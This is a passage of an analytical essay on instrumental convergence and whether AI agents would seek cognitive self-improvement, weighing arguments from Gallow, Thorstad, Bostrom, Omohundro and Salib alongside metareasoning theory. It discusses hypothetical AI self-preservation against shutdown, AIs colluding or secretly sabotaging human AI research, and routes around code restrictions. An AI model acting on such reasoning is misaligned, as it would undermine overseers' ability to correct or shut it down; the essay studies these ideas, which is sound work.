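Gallow has a good reason for using such detailed worlds. A Sia who most wants to calculate the digits of π might prefer not to take time away from her calculations to improve herself, and a model that ignored how she spends her time would rule out that possibility in advance.

The independence condition goes much further than this. Sia might calculate a trillion digits in two worlds but upgrade herself first in only one of them. Under independence, we can't infer how much she likes one world from how much she likes the other. But then it is hard to say that she wants digits at all. Someone who wants digits values worlds with the same number of digits alike, and upgrading helps by making worlds with more digits more probable. Some readers of Gallow's draft objected to the independence condition because they expected an agent to value similar worlds similarly.

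Tarsney avoids the problem by attaching utilities to final outcomes, however the agent reaches them. This assumption matters, as a small example shows. Suppose a coin toss will decide which of two prizes an agent gets, unless the agent first improves itself, at no cost, so that it can tell the prizes apart and take the one it prefers. If agents care only about the prizes, practically all of them will choose to improve, since the better of two prizes is worth more than an even chance of each.

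Now suppose, as Gallow's model requires, that each prize counts as a different outcome depending on whether the agent improved itself first, and that how much the agent likes each of the four outcomes is independent of how much it likes the others. If these likings follow bell curves of equal width, about 70% of agents will improve themselves. If half of the variation in an agent's liking comes from the prize itself and half from the particular way of getting it, the figure is 75%. So independence weakens the case for improvement in this example, but most agents still improve themselves.

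Dropping independence would not by itself overturn Proposition 3 either. The mirror-image argument also works for an agent that values similar worlds similarly, as long as the agent and its mirror image are equally likely. Improvement has the advantage because each agent uses it to pick its own favourite.

That advantage can disappear if improving also reduces an agent's utility. Suppose again that agents care only about the prizes, that their liking for each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and that every agent loses the same amount of utility by improving. Before that loss, an agent gains half the difference between its values for the two prizes, so one that likes them almost equally gains almost nothing. More than half of the agents will refuse to improve if the loss is above about 0.48. Even in a model that favours the value claim this strongly, whether the pursuit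 claim is true depends on the size of the loss.

### Choices that open further choices

Gallow rejects most of Bostrom's list, but he finds that Sia will tend to favour choices that leave her more choices later. In his example, she is offered a different prize each day and can either take it, which ends the game, or wait.

Suppose there are ten prizes. A resolute Sia has ten complete plans, one for each prize, and nine of them begin with waiting. If she instead reasons backwards, she waits whenever she prefers a later prize to today's. Either way, if she is equally likely to like each prize best, she has a 90% chance of waiting on the first day.

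He uses similar reasoning to support Bostrom's claim that agents will try to keep their current desires. Suppose Sia can either keep her desires and later choose between outcomes a and b, or change them so that she will choose a. She compares the better of the two worlds where she keeps her desires with the one world where she changes them. If how much she likes each of the three worlds is drawn from the same distribution, she has a two-in-three chance of keeping her desires.

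A free improvement that reveals an option Sia would have overlooked does much the same for her. It gives her the better of two outcomes where she would have had only one, so by Gallow's reasoning she should be more likely than not to want it. He doesn't draw this conclusion, and one reason to be careful with it is that improvement can also use up choices. If Sia spends the first nine days of the game studying, she has only one prize left to consider on the tenth.

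Gallow gives a different warning, that a choice can make further choices possible without guaranteeing them. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same decision again. Most complete plans therefore begin with a round of roulette, so if Sia's desires are random and she commits to a plan, she will probably play. The risk of death doesn't deter her in general, because with random desires she is as likely to value being dead as anything else. For the same reason, she would probably choose a risky upgrade that led to many further decisions, so her choice would not be evidence that the upgrade was worth its risk.

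Counting choices is also a poor guide when the choices hardly differ. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, makes this point against a theorem by Turner and colleagues. The theorem implies that most ways of assigning rewards to states favour avoiding shutdown, because an agent that has shut down stays in a single state forever. Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most ways of assigning rewards favour going there.

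A defender of the theorem could accept this, but then designers could make an agent safe by telling it about Dreamland. Or the defender could say that a sophisticated agent would notice how similar the states are and value them similarly. Thorstad has some sympathy with that reply, but accepting it means giving up the method of counting. An upgrade that showed an agent a thousand new ways to count sheep would add a thousand choices but be worth nothing to almost anyone. How much an agent gains from new choices depends on how much they differ in serving its goal, and we can't find that out by counting them.

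### A model with enhancement in it

One reader of the draft complained that none of the models contained an action resembling the ones on Bostrom's list. The reader thought Gallow's one-off decisions were irrelevant because instrumental convergence is about getting into a better position for later. The reader proposed a world described by 1,000 numbers and lasting 1,000,000 steps, with a random utility function over its whole history. Ordinary actions make small changes to the numbers. Other actions improve the agent's technology, which makes its later changes larger, or its intelligence, which helps it predict what its actions will do. It seemed clear to the reader that most agents would make these improvements early and use the added power for the remaining steps.

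Gallow answered that he was not at all confident about what random agents would do there. He saw two opposing biases: an early investment that allows more choices later is part of more plans, which makes it more likely, but those plans are also less predictable, which makes them less likely. He had no idea which bias was stronger. He stood by his proof that, for any two plans, Sia is as likely to prefer the first to the second as the second to the first.

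The reader replied that this was true but answered a different question. Almost every agent's best plan could begin with the same investment, even though an agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two complete plans. That seems right, and Gallow's prize game shows it. With ten prizes, Sia is equally likely to prefer taking the first or waiting for the second, but nine times out of ten she begins by waiting.

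To remove both of Gallow's biases, the reader suggested a version in which an upgrade leaves the number of available actions unchanged. Each action can move one of the numbers up or down by 0.01 before the upgrade and by 0.1 after it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the game lasts 1,000 steps. Without the upgrade, an agent can move a given number by at most 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If the upgrade takes one step, the agent can then move the number by up to 999 × 0.1 = 99.9. An agent that wants to move it by 50 in either direction needs the upgrade, while one that wants to move it by just 0.01 has no use for it.

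Whether an upgrade is worth pursuing also depends on how many steps it takes. An upgrade that took 900 of the 1,000 steps would leave time to move the number by 100 × 0.1 = 10, which is no further than before. If it took any longer, the agent could not move the number as far as it could without the upgrade. In the reader's proposal, the agent has a million steps and the upgrade appears to take a single action, so it would use almost none of the agent's time. No one in the exchange worked out what random agents would do, but the reader's guess seems good on those terms. The model supports the claim that agents will pursue better cognition when an improvement takes little time compared with the time left to use it.

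The model is more relevant to technology than to cognition. Being able to make larger changes to the numbers is like having a stronger arm, and an agent that already knows the best sequence of actions gains nothing from better predictions. The reader acknowledged that putting intelligence into the model would require a bounded agent, one that can't work out every consequence of its actions. Such an agent would also have to use some of its steps to think.

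All of these models describe what an agent with random desires would do, and Thorstad questions whether that tells us much about real agents. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a possible agent that would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become that agent. Adding blackmail and murder as options gives many more possible agents that would commit crimes, but it doesn't make him any more likely to be one of them. He aims this argument at Turner and colleagues, but it also applies to Gallow's even odds. Gallow sets aside the possibility that training Sia for a task would make her more likely to want to do it. If training does have that effect, we can't tell from random desires alone whether many or few capable agents will pursue better cognition.

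### How far an agent pursues a goal

An agent that is sure to pursue better cognition may still pursue only a little of it. Thorstad starts from the same gap in Bostrom's thesis as Gallow, and his Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit correspond roughly to Gallow's two halves of the thesis. He also adds Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

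Thorstad illustrates the differences with money, which would help him achieve many of his goals. He pursues it, in that he hopes to be paid every month. But he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people go further and seek permanent control over everyone else, and Thorstad thinks this is partly because most of us find the prospect unappealing.

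Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about AI systems, which might desire power to some extent but not strongly enough to seek human extinction. They compare this to a state that seeks power but doesn't obliterate every competitor, because it also gives some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) locates the difficulty in arguments that consider one goal at a time. A means that serves one of an agent's goals may obstruct the others, so a prediction about the agent must account for all of its goals and how it weighs them. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even with a single goal, one needs an account of what it is for a means to "promote" it.

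Thorstad's distinction also applies to cognition. Most people learn to read, many learn a trade or take a degree, and hardly anyone studies full-time for life. Someone who stops after a degree has pursued better cognition and found it useful. We can't infer that they will enrol again, because the next course may teach them less and they would have to give up something else to take it. Similarly, the pursuit claim can be true even if the no-limit claim is false.

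An agent with a single goal also gives something up by continuing to think. A Sia who cares only about delivering milk has none of the scruples that keep Thorstad from robbing a bank, but she still has a reason to stop planning and go to the shop.

Even if an agent will eventually stop improving its cognition, it may not stop early. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit concerns a very high degree of pursuit, which can still be finite. An agent might improve itself until it could outwit every human, decide that the next improvement was not worth the resources, and stop there. The no-limit claim would be false of that agent, but the people dealing with it would have little reason to be reassured.

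## What thinking costs an agent, measured by its own goal

An agent considering another round of improvement has to weigh its cost, which depends on what the agent wants. Gallow remarked that a cost is something the agent doesn't want. He used this against people who expected improvement to cost a superintelligence little, but it applies equally to anyone who expects improvement to cost a lot. If we know nothing about an agent's goal, we can't say what an hour of its thinking costs.

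How much an agent loses by upgrading its cognition, measured by its own goal, depends on how much time, energy and material the upgrade uses and how much the agent loses with each unit. Only the loss per unit depends on what the agent wants. The amount used depends on engineering, and a superintelligence may well find ways to reduce it. So the people Gallow was answering could be right without assuming much about Sia's desires, as long as she cares about time and energy only as means to something else. They would be wrong about a Sia who disliked the process of becoming smarter, because she would still dislike it however little energy it used.

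Whether an improvement is a gain can depend on the goal used to judge it. Bostrom gives the example of the handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms. The looms made textile production more efficient, but the weavers may have had good reasons to resist them, because they expected their skills to become obsolete.

### What an agent gives up in order to think

People often find hard thinking unpleasant. A student may stop studying because she is tired, and her tiredness is a cost even if she has nothing better to do that evening. An agent whose only goal is to make paperclips has no such aversion to effort. Its only cost of thinking is the opportunity cost, which is the paperclips it would have made by putting the same resources to their best other use.

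One source of this cost is delay, which matters if the goal depends on when something happens, as with Sia's quart of milk, or if opportunities shrink while the agent thinks. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible a century from now may lose nothing by planning for a day, but it loses a great deal if a competitor is buying up the steel in the meantime.

Thinking also takes energy and hardware. A computer uses electricity that could have run the agent's machines, and metal that could have become paperclips. The agent can't recover the electricity, but it can melt the computer down when it finishes planning. It therefore gives up only what it could have done with the metal in the meantime, plus whatever it loses in recycling.

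Knowledge takes up storage for as long as the agent keeps it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that storing a list of suppliers uses resources that could otherwise make two paperclips a year, and that the agent has a 1% chance each year of needing the list. The agent should keep it only if having it when needed would save more than 200 paperclips.

Gathering evidence can use up the very things an agent wants. To find out how much bending a paperclip can take, the agent may have to bend a few until they break. If it breaks ten, it has ten fewer paperclips. Bostrom adds that new technology takes effort to learn and to fit in with the technology already there. Similarly, an agent might have to reorganise its memory before it could use a better planning method.

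These losses can overlap, so adding them all up may count the same loss twice. If the agent's only machine can either plan for an hour or make 100 paperclips, an agent that plans for an hour makes 100 fewer paperclips. The delay and the forgone action are the same loss. If the machine would otherwise have stood idle, an agent with no aversion to effort loses only the electricity, and it loses nothing if it has no other use for the electricity.

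### As many paperclips as possible, or exactly 32

Suppose an agent wants to make as many paperclips as possible and has 1,000 kilograms of wire, enough for a million one-gram paperclips. (The figures are illustrative.) It spoils 20% of the wire it uses, so it can expect to make 800,000. If it turns 50 kilograms into a computer that designs a better process, it will spoil only 10% of the remaining 950 kilograms and make 855,000. A second computer of the same size would reduce the waste to 7%, but with only 900 kilograms left, the agent would make 837,000. So it should build one computer and stop, even though it knows how to get a better process.

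The result changes if the agent can melt each computer down once the design is ready. It can then use all of its wire for paperclips, making 900,000 with one computer or 930,000 with two. Whether this agent should stop thinking early therefore depends on how much of the material it uses for thinking can be recovered.

Once an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips has made them, it has no use for the other 999 kilograms of wire. Bostrom discusses such an agent in a footnote. It could use spare resources to verify that it really has 32 paperclips that meet the specification, correct any mistake, and then run more batches of tests. Each batch would achieve much less than the one before, but the agent would continue as long as no alternative had higher expected utility. Bostrom says this would happen if the agent faced "no relevant cost". The law professor Peter Salib gives a similar example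 in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), an AI whose task is to clean the dust from exactly one room. It might consume large shares of the world's resources as it endlessly rechecked its work. Salib doesn't repeat Bostrom's condition about cost, and without it the conclusion doesn't follow.

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent has made a mistake, and that each check catches 90% of any mistakes that remain. The first check raises the chance of success from 99% to 99.9%, the second to 99.99%, and the third to 99.999%. An infinite series of checks would add only one percentage point. If checking has no downside, even the hundredth check is worth making. But suppose the agent has a slight aversion to using resources, and counts each check as a loss equal to a thousandth of a percentage point of success. The fourth check would gain less than that, so the agent stops after three.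 If the aversion were a million times weaker, the agent would stop after nine, so the size of the aversion hardly matters here as long as it isn't zero.

This assumes that every check is equally good at finding the remaining mistakes. If the agent has misunderstood what counts as a paperclip, repeating the same check won't help, so it would have to think of a different kind of check. An agent with a modest goal can therefore have a reason to want better cognition, not just more of it. Still, no improvement can be worth more to the agent than the chance that it is wrong.

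A deadline also limits how long the agent can keep checking. Suppose it needs the 32 paperclips within 40 hours, and each takes an hour to make. It can spend the eight spare hours planning or checking and still reach its goal. If fewer than 32 paperclips would be worthless to it, a ninth hour of planning would make it fail completely, unless the planning had shown it how to work faster. The agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has no spare hours, because every hour of its machine's time could produce another paperclip.

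So the objection from cost applies most directly to the agent with the unbounded goal, which is the kind people usually have in mind when they worry about endless self-improvement. It has a use for every kilogram and every hour, so thinking always takes resources it could have used elsewhere. Better thinking may also advance its goal enormously, so how much it should think depends on both what it gains and what it gives up. The agent with the satiable goal gives up almost nothing by thinking, but it also has almost nothing to gain, and if it goes on thinking forever, it does so only because nothing else is worth doing.

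Even this agent may have other uses for its resources, such as guarding the paperclips or keeping them from rusting. Either might raise its chance of success more than counting them again.

Whether a small aversion to using resources would stop an AI from improving itself without limit depends on what else the AI wants. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* lists an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, or to be as unintelligent as possible, among the rare cases in which an AI's goal would limit its growth. A much weaker aversion is enough to limit the agent that wants 32 paperclips, but it would do little to limit the agent that wants as many as possible. If that second agent counted each kilogram it used as a loss of one paperclip, it would still turn practically every kilogram into about 900 paperclips.

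### The risk of ending up with different goals

Self-modification also risks changing an agent's goals, however little energy or time it takes. Omohundro warned of this when he first argued for the drive to self-improvement. He imagined an agent that loves books but acquires the goal of burning them, through a mutation or at an arsonist's suggestion. *The Basic AI Drives*, which Omohundro (2024) republished in Polish, also mentions the simpler danger that a change might stop the agent from working at all. Either outcome would be catastrophic by the agent's present goals.

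An agent can weigh the risk that an upgrade will change its goal against the expected gain. Suppose the book-loving agent expects to save 100 books as it is and 120 if the upgrade works, but there is a chance q that the upgrade will make it lose interest in books and save none. The upgrade is worth having if (1 − q) × 120 is more than 100, so the agent should accept any risk below about 17%. If a failed upgrade would instead turn it into an arsonist that burns 100 books, the agent should accept only a risk below about 9%.

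For the agent that wants 32 paperclips and is already 99% sure of having them, the limit is much lower. Even a perfect upgrade could add only one percentage point to its chance of success. The agent has enough energy to improve itself, but it should refuse any upgrade that carries more than a 1% risk of producing a version that would melt the paperclips down.

The self-examination that Omohundro expected to come first could take a long time because, as he pointed out, the designers of early systems may have left the goals implicit in a complicated algorithm. Such a system would have to work out its goals before it could protect them. It would also have to state them clearly enough for later versions of itself, which will seek to make changes of their own.

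All this assumes that the agent judges a change by the goals it has now. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) examines whether agents that learn they can rewrite themselves will want to do so. It raises the possibility that a highly intelligent system might switch to a goal that is easier to achieve. An agent that judged the future by whatever goal it would have by then could count the switch as a gain, but one that maximises its present utility function would not, because adopting an easier goal usually does nothing to achieve the current one.

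There are exceptions, because changing its goals sometimes helps an agent achieve the old ones. Omohundro credits Carl Shulman with one example, in which an agent gives itself a desire to retaliate against anyone who harms it, even when retaliating harms the agent too, and lets others see this desire. If that deters them, the agent may achieve its original goals better.

### Salib's argument that AIs will not want to improve themselves

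Salib builds a general case against self-improvement on the danger of changed goals. The usual argument that superhuman AI threatens people says that a capable system could have almost any goal, that it will seek resources and protect itself whatever its goal is, and that nobody knows how to make sure it has the right one. Salib replies that all this applies equally to an AI that is thinking of creating something more capable than itself. (He credits Joshua Gans with an earlier version of the idea, which relied on economic models and stronger assumptions.)

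He considers how an AI might try to make an improved version of itself safe. If a paperclip maker builds a stronger system and tells it to collect steel, the new system may start by dismantling its creator. If the paperclip maker instead copies its own goal into the new system, and that goal is to maximise the paperclips that *it* makes, the new system will try to maximise its own output and become a stronger rival for the same wire.

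An AI and its successor could instead share an objective function, the formula that scores an AI's behaviour in training. Salib thinks that even this would not be enough, because an AI may learn to value something that merely went along with high scores. In an experiment he describes, researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Training always included more chests than keys, so collecting every key helped the AI earn rewards. When the researchers then put it in a place with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest. Similarly, an AI that earned its rewards by bending wire into paperclips might come to value the bending. A successor with the same objective function might discover that casting is more efficient and come to value casting instead, in which case the original would consider it a failure, however many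 paperclips it made.

The original AI can't just copy its actual values into the successor, because its learned goals are spread across billions of numbers that nobody knows how to interpret. Salib expects the AI to have the same difficulty interpreting them. Retraining itself instead of building a separate successor doesn't solve the problem. Salib, posting as petersalib on the AI Alignment Forum, told readers who raised this possibility that the changed AI might not share the original's goals, and would then not want to change back.

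Two other methods avoid retraining. An AI could make exact copies of itself. But training rewards an AI for what it does, so Salib thinks its goals will probably refer to itself, and each copy would again be a rival. The AI could also move to faster hardware, which he accepts carries relatively little risk. But this might require building a chip factory, which people could notice, and a mind running at a very different speed might develop new priorities.

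The claim about copies is weaker than the rest. Bostrom thought that software agents, which can easily duplicate themselves, might not care whether any particular copy survives, as long as something with the same goals does. An AI trained on its own results could learn a goal that refers to itself, but it could also learn to value the results whoever produces them. We can't tell from the experiment with the chests whether the AI valued having the keys itself or would have accepted another AI collecting them.

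### Which ability comes first

In Salib's account, whether an AI will hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk of doing so, and solving alignment, which here means ensuring that an improved version keeps the AI's goals. Of the six possible orders, only the two where alignment comes last ever lead the AI to decline, because of the risk, an improvement it could make.

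Salib thinks that an AI will most likely recognise the risk first, then become able to improve itself, and solve alignment last. To recognise the risk, it must understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself deliberately, it must also be able to do advanced research in machine learning. Alignment is harder still, because few of the many ways to make a more capable AI are likely to preserve its goals. He adds that most people can follow the argument about risk, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has solved alignment. He therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time at about human ability, at least if the AIs can influence it. This condition makes the prediction hard to test, because people can keep improving AI whatever the AIs prefer.

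If Anyone Builds It, in *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, takes the opposite view that "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will." It suggests that an AI which emerged from today's training methods might work out how to make a much more comprehensible AI that could understand itself. If so, the period in which an AI can improve itself but can't protect its goals might be short. It might be especially short for an AI with a simple, explicit goal, because that AI would have less to preserve. Salib's argument would then offer the least protection against AIs with a single simple goal, such as making paperclips.

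A bigger problem for Salib is that an AI could fear an improvement and still make it. He shows that an AI has a reason not to improve itself, but the AI has to weigh that reason against others, just as it has to weigh an improvement's usefulness against the resources it takes. The book-loving agent could understand the danger and still accept a 10% chance of losing its goals if losing them would only make it indifferent to books. An AI could also lower the risk by making small changes, or by testing an improved copy on a machine that the copy doesn't control. Salib's reply that a changed AI wouldn't want to change back doesn't apply to testing a copy, because the original is still in charge and can delete the copy.

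An AI that expects to be switched off anyway has even more reason to take the risk. Salib himself notes that people are likely to stop running old models once they have better ones. Suppose the book-loving agent has an 80% chance of being switched off before it can save any books, and the upgrade would remove this danger. Its expected total without the upgrade falls from 100 books to 20. It should now accept any risk of indifference below about 83%, because (1 − 0.83) × 120 is roughly 20.

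Competition among AIs could have the same effect. Each AI might prefer that none of them improve, but improve itself anyway for fear that the others will. Salib thinks AIs could avoid this more easily than people can, because there may be only a few of them, some may be exact copies, and they might show each other their code. He also suggests that they could secretly sabotage human research into better AI. But he concedes in a footnote that one AI may not be able to understand another's code, in which case sharing code would not help them trust each other. If an AI could read another's goals well enough to trust it, it could presumably check a successor's goals in the same way, and would have less reason to avoid building one.

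On a podcast from Lawfare, which published the paper, Salib put his conclusion more modestly. He said that if AIs can recognise the risk before they can improve themselves, the danger of runaway improvement should be "somewhat lower" than in the standard story. The argument supports this modest conclusion because it shows that self-improvement can have a large downside for an agent, though the downside differs greatly between methods and the agent may be able to reduce it.

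### Advice, tools and more resources

Because different methods carry such different risks, an agent that wants better decisions may prefer to buy advice, as Bostrom's agent with a reliable expert does, rather than modify its own mind. Suppose an adviser charges 3 units per question, and an upgrade that lets the agent answer such questions itself costs 60 once. The upgrade is cheaper only if the agent has more than 20 questions. Advice also leaves the agent's goals unchanged, unless the adviser can persuade the agent to change them, like the arsonist in Omohundro's example.

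It can also build a tool. A chess program that plays endings badly could rewrite how it evaluates positions, or it could look them up in a table of solved endings. The table takes up storage but doesn't change the rest of the program. Omohundro expected a system that couldn't change its own code to build a separate agent, and he also suggested that it could add a layer of software on top of itself and improve that instead. Both would serve the same purpose as the table. He presented them as ways around a restriction, but they are also ways around a cost. A separate agent with its own goals brings back the danger that Salib describes, which a table of endings avoids because it has no goals.

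The agent could instead gather resources. Suppose the paperclip maximizer can use 50 kilograms of its wire either to build the first computer or to mount an expedition that brings back 150 kilograms. The expedition leaves it with 1,100 kilograms, enough for 880,000 paperclips at 20% waste, compared with 855,000 if it builds the computer. If it can do only one, it should send the expedition. But if it can build the computer afterwards, the computer will add 65,000 paperclips rather than 55,000, because it will reduce waste on a larger supply of wire. In that case, gathering resources only postpones the thinking.

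Whether such substitutes count against the claim that agents will improve their own cognition depends on what counts as part of the agent, and the usual categories don't settle this. Salib says narrow tools with no awareness of their own goals would not be self-improving, even if people used them to make AI more capable, though he considers that use a serious danger. Bostrom classifies more efficient algorithms that speed up an agent's own mental functions as better technology rather than cognitive enhancement.

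If only changes to an agent's original mind count as improving its cognition, then many agents will have no reason to improve it, since they can get what they need from a tool. The objection from cost would defeat the pursuit claim in those cases, but we would learn little from it about how capable the agents become. A chess program with a perfect table of endings, for example, plays endings as well as one that has learned to work them out. If tools also count, an agent that builds one instead of rewriting itself has improved its cognition using fewer resources, and the pursuit claim survives.

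It seems better to count a tool when the agent controls it and can rely on it for later decisions. The program that keeps its table of endings has made a lasting gain in reasoning ability or knowledge, wherever the machine stores the table. An agent that gets one answer and then forgets it has made no such gain, nor has one whose adviser may refuse to help tomorrow. This leaves the objection with fewer but better counterexamples, which are agents like the one with 32 paperclips and a slight aversion to using resources. After a few checks, that agent has no use for a better answer from any source.

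In the limiting case, an agent gives up thinking altogether. The LessWrong Wiki describes two AIs with the same goals and says the less capable one may conclude that it should destroy itself so that the stronger can take over. Salib also accepts that an AI might gladly be replaced by a successor that fully shared its priorities. Such an agent wants the best available thinking to serve its goal, but it doesn't need to do that thinking itself.

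## When a rational agent stops thinking

An agent that thinks before it acts has to keep deciding whether to think further. Researchers call this metareasoning, or reasoning about reasoning. A chess player does it when she decides to stop comparing two moves and play one, even though she has ten minutes left on her clock.

In 1968, a year after his paper on free information, I. J. Good suggested that a chess program could choose which lines of play to examine by how much each was likely to improve its move. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed this idea into a general theory in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991) and related work, and used it to control a program that played Othello. They treated a computation as an action, and weighed the time it takes against how much it was likely to improve the choice of move.

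The value of computation is how much a further step of thinking is expected to improve the agent's decision, minus the cost of that step. An agent should stop thinking when no available computation has a positive value. The 80% signal about the two boxes was worth 30 units before subtracting its price. At a price of 3 units, buying it has a value of 27, so the agent should buy it.

Russell and Wefald's own definition, as *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives it, also counts what the agent can gain by continuing to think in the best way after this step, minus the cost of those later steps. The two definitions give different values when a step is useful only because of what the agent can do next.

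### A limit on how long to think

Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, proved that a rational agent can't expect to think for very long about a decision if each step has a fixed cost. V(now) is the value the agent expects if it decides at once, V(perfect) is the value it would expect if it could learn everything relevant for free before deciding, and c is the cost of a step. The difference V(perfect) − V(now) is the value of perfect information. N is the number of steps the agent ends up taking, which it usually can't know in advance.

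The proof compares the best plan for thinking with these two extremes:

1. However the agent thinks, its final choice can't be worth more on average than V(perfect).
2. It pays c for each step, so its expected result is at most V(perfect) − c × E[N], where E[N] is the expected number of steps.
3. Deciding at once is one of the plans open to it, so the best plan must be worth at least V(now).
4. Therefore V(perfect) − c × E[N] is at least V(now), which rearranges to

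E[N] ≤ (V(perfect) − V(now)) / c

An agent guessing between the boxes expects 50 units, and one that knew where the prize was would get 100. Thinking can therefore add at most 50 units, so at 3 units a step the agent should expect to take at most 50 / 3, or about 16.7, steps.

For a single decision, the cost of thinking refutes the claim that a capable agent will seek better cognition without limit. If the value at stake is finite and every step of thinking costs at least some fixed amount, the best plan stops thinking and acts with probability 1. Hay and colleagues add that a plan with an infinite expected number of steps would be infinitely bad, because its expected costs would be infinite while its benefits would be finite.

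The assumption of a fixed cost, which they describe as a simplification, matters here. Suppose the first step costs 3 units and each later step costs half as much as the one before. An endless series of steps would then cost 6 units in total, and the agent might have no reason to stop. An agent that keeps finding ways to lower the cost of thinking could be in this position.

The bound also rises with the prize. With a prize of 1,000 units, it would be about 167 steps, though the agent might want far fewer. It falls if the agent has a good alternative to opening a box. An agent that could take 90 units for certain would gain at most 10 more by finding the prize. At 3 units a signal, it should take the 90 without buying any signals, because it would need at least two just to become more than 90% sure where the prize was.

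### Looking one step ahead

An agent that considers only the next step can stop much too early. Suppose it has bought one signal, which makes it 80% sure that the prize is in the left-hand box. A second signal, equally reliable and independent of the first, might agree and make the agent about 94% sure, or disagree and make the two boxes equally likely again. Either way, the agent would gain nothing by switching to the right-hand box, so the second signal is worth nothing on its own, and an agent that looks one step ahead won't pay 3 units for it.

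But the agent should carry on. If it buys a second signal, and a third when the first two disagree, its chance of guessing correctly rises from 80% to 89.6%, which is worth 9.6 units. It always buys the second signal and needs the third 32% of the time, so the expected cost is 3 + 0.32 × 3 = 3.96 units and the expected net gain is 5.64 units.

After a third signal, one box is ahead by one, as it was after the first, so the same argument applies. The best plan at this price is to keep buying until one box is ahead by two signals. An agent that follows this plan guesses correctly about 94% of the time and buys 2.9 signals on average. It can expect 85.3 units after paying for them, compared with 77 if it stopped after one signal. Waiting for a lead of three would make it right more than 98% of the time but lower its expected total to 83.9 units.

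The agent expects to buy about three signals, although the bound allows more than 16. The bound is this loose because it allows for an agent whose thinking costs as much as it gains.

Some agents will spend far more than the average. If the first two signals disagree, the agent knows no more than it did at the start. It can't recover the 6 units it has spent, and it has the same reason to buy a signal as before. About one agent in 9,000 will see eight such pairs in a row and go on to spend at least 54 units on a decision with only 50 at stake. Hay and colleagues use a similar example to refute the idea that a rational agent never spends more on a decision than the decision is worth. They remark that the best plan can even "compute forever", though by their theorem this has probability zero.

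They also proved that an agent that looks one step ahead never keeps thinking when a perfect planner would stop. In one of their tests, agents had to pick the best of 25 actions and could simulate them first, with a penalty for each simulation. As the penalty shrank, the one-step planner soon stopped improving, because it quickly reached a point where no single simulation could change its choice. An agent that considered any number of further simulations, but of only one action at a time, did better than every other method they tried.

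Looking one step ahead is safe if no single step would be worth its cost, either now or in any position that further thinking could lead to. The boxes don't meet this condition because a disagreement returns the agent to a tie, where the next signal is worth much more than 3 units.

An agent estimating how often an untried action succeeds will eventually meet the condition, because each new trial changes its estimate less than the last. Suppose success is worth 1, the alternative is worth 0.5 for certain, and the agent initially considers every success rate equally likely. If a simulated trial costs 0.01, the agent should run at most 22 trials, according to another theorem in the paper. This limit applies to every run, whereas the general bound limits only the average.

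Hay and colleagues modified a strong program for the board game Go so that it stopped simulating games once another simulation seemed too unlikely to change its move, and saved the unused simulations for later moves. The opportunity cost of a simulation was therefore whatever it might have added to a later move. They couldn't calculate this, so they tried different values and kept one that worked well.

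On a small board, with 10,000 simulations available per move, the modified program beat the standard one in 64% of games. It also used a different method to choose which games to simulate, so not all of the improvement came from stopping at the right time. Its advantage was largest when the number of simulations was moderate. With too few, stopping early led to bad moves, and with plenty, the simulations saved for later moves added little.

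### When a little information is worth nothing

The second signal is worthless on its own because it can't improve the agent's choice. In 1984, the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed more generally that in a wide class of decisions, a very small amount of information has no value at the margin. Chade and Schlee (2000), in *Increasing Returns in the Value of Information*, point out that if the first small amount adds nothing but some larger amount is useful, the returns to information must increase over some range.

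Suppose an agent has to set a dial somewhere between 0 and 10. The right setting is equally likely to be 0 or 10, and the agent loses the square of its error. Without help, it should choose 5 and lose 25 units. If it can buy a signal that is right with probability q, it should move the dial towards whichever end the signal favours. This reduces its expected loss by 100 × (q − 0.5)² units. Raising the accuracy from 50% to 51% is worth only 0.01 units, because a signal slightly better than chance justifies only a slight turn of the dial. Raising it from 99% to 100% is worth 0.99 units.

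Now suppose that each percentage point of accuracy costs 0.4 units. Improving by thirty points would cost 12 units and gain only 9, but improving by all fifty would cost 20 and gain 25, so the agent should do that. At 0.6 units a point, all fifty would cost 30, and the agent should not improve at all. The last few points are worth more than 0.6 each, but the agent can't reach them without first gaining the many that are worth less. A fairly small cost can therefore keep a rational agent completely ignorant, even when a slightly smaller one would lead it to learn everything.

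But when the agent is guessing between the two boxes and thinks them equally likely, each percentage point of accuracy is worth one unit from the start, because even a weak signal is enough to break a tie. An agent that is already 90% sure of one box gains nothing until the signal is more than 90% accurate. Chade and Schlee note that Radner and Stiglitz themselves gave a few examples of decreasing returns. In a later article, *Another look at the Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, Chade and Schlee point out that the original result assumed finitely many possible facts and signals, which rules out most studies of how much information to buy, and they give conditions that apply more widely.

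*A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information*, by De Lara and Gilotte, gives the refinement most relevant to instrumental convergence. It identifies a condition under which the first small amount of information has no marginal value. The condition depends only on the information and how it varies, so it holds whatever the agent wants. Where information meets this condition, agents with widely different final goals all have the same reason not to spend resources on just a little of it. This convergent reason against learning is weak, since the same agents might all gain from acquiring a lot.

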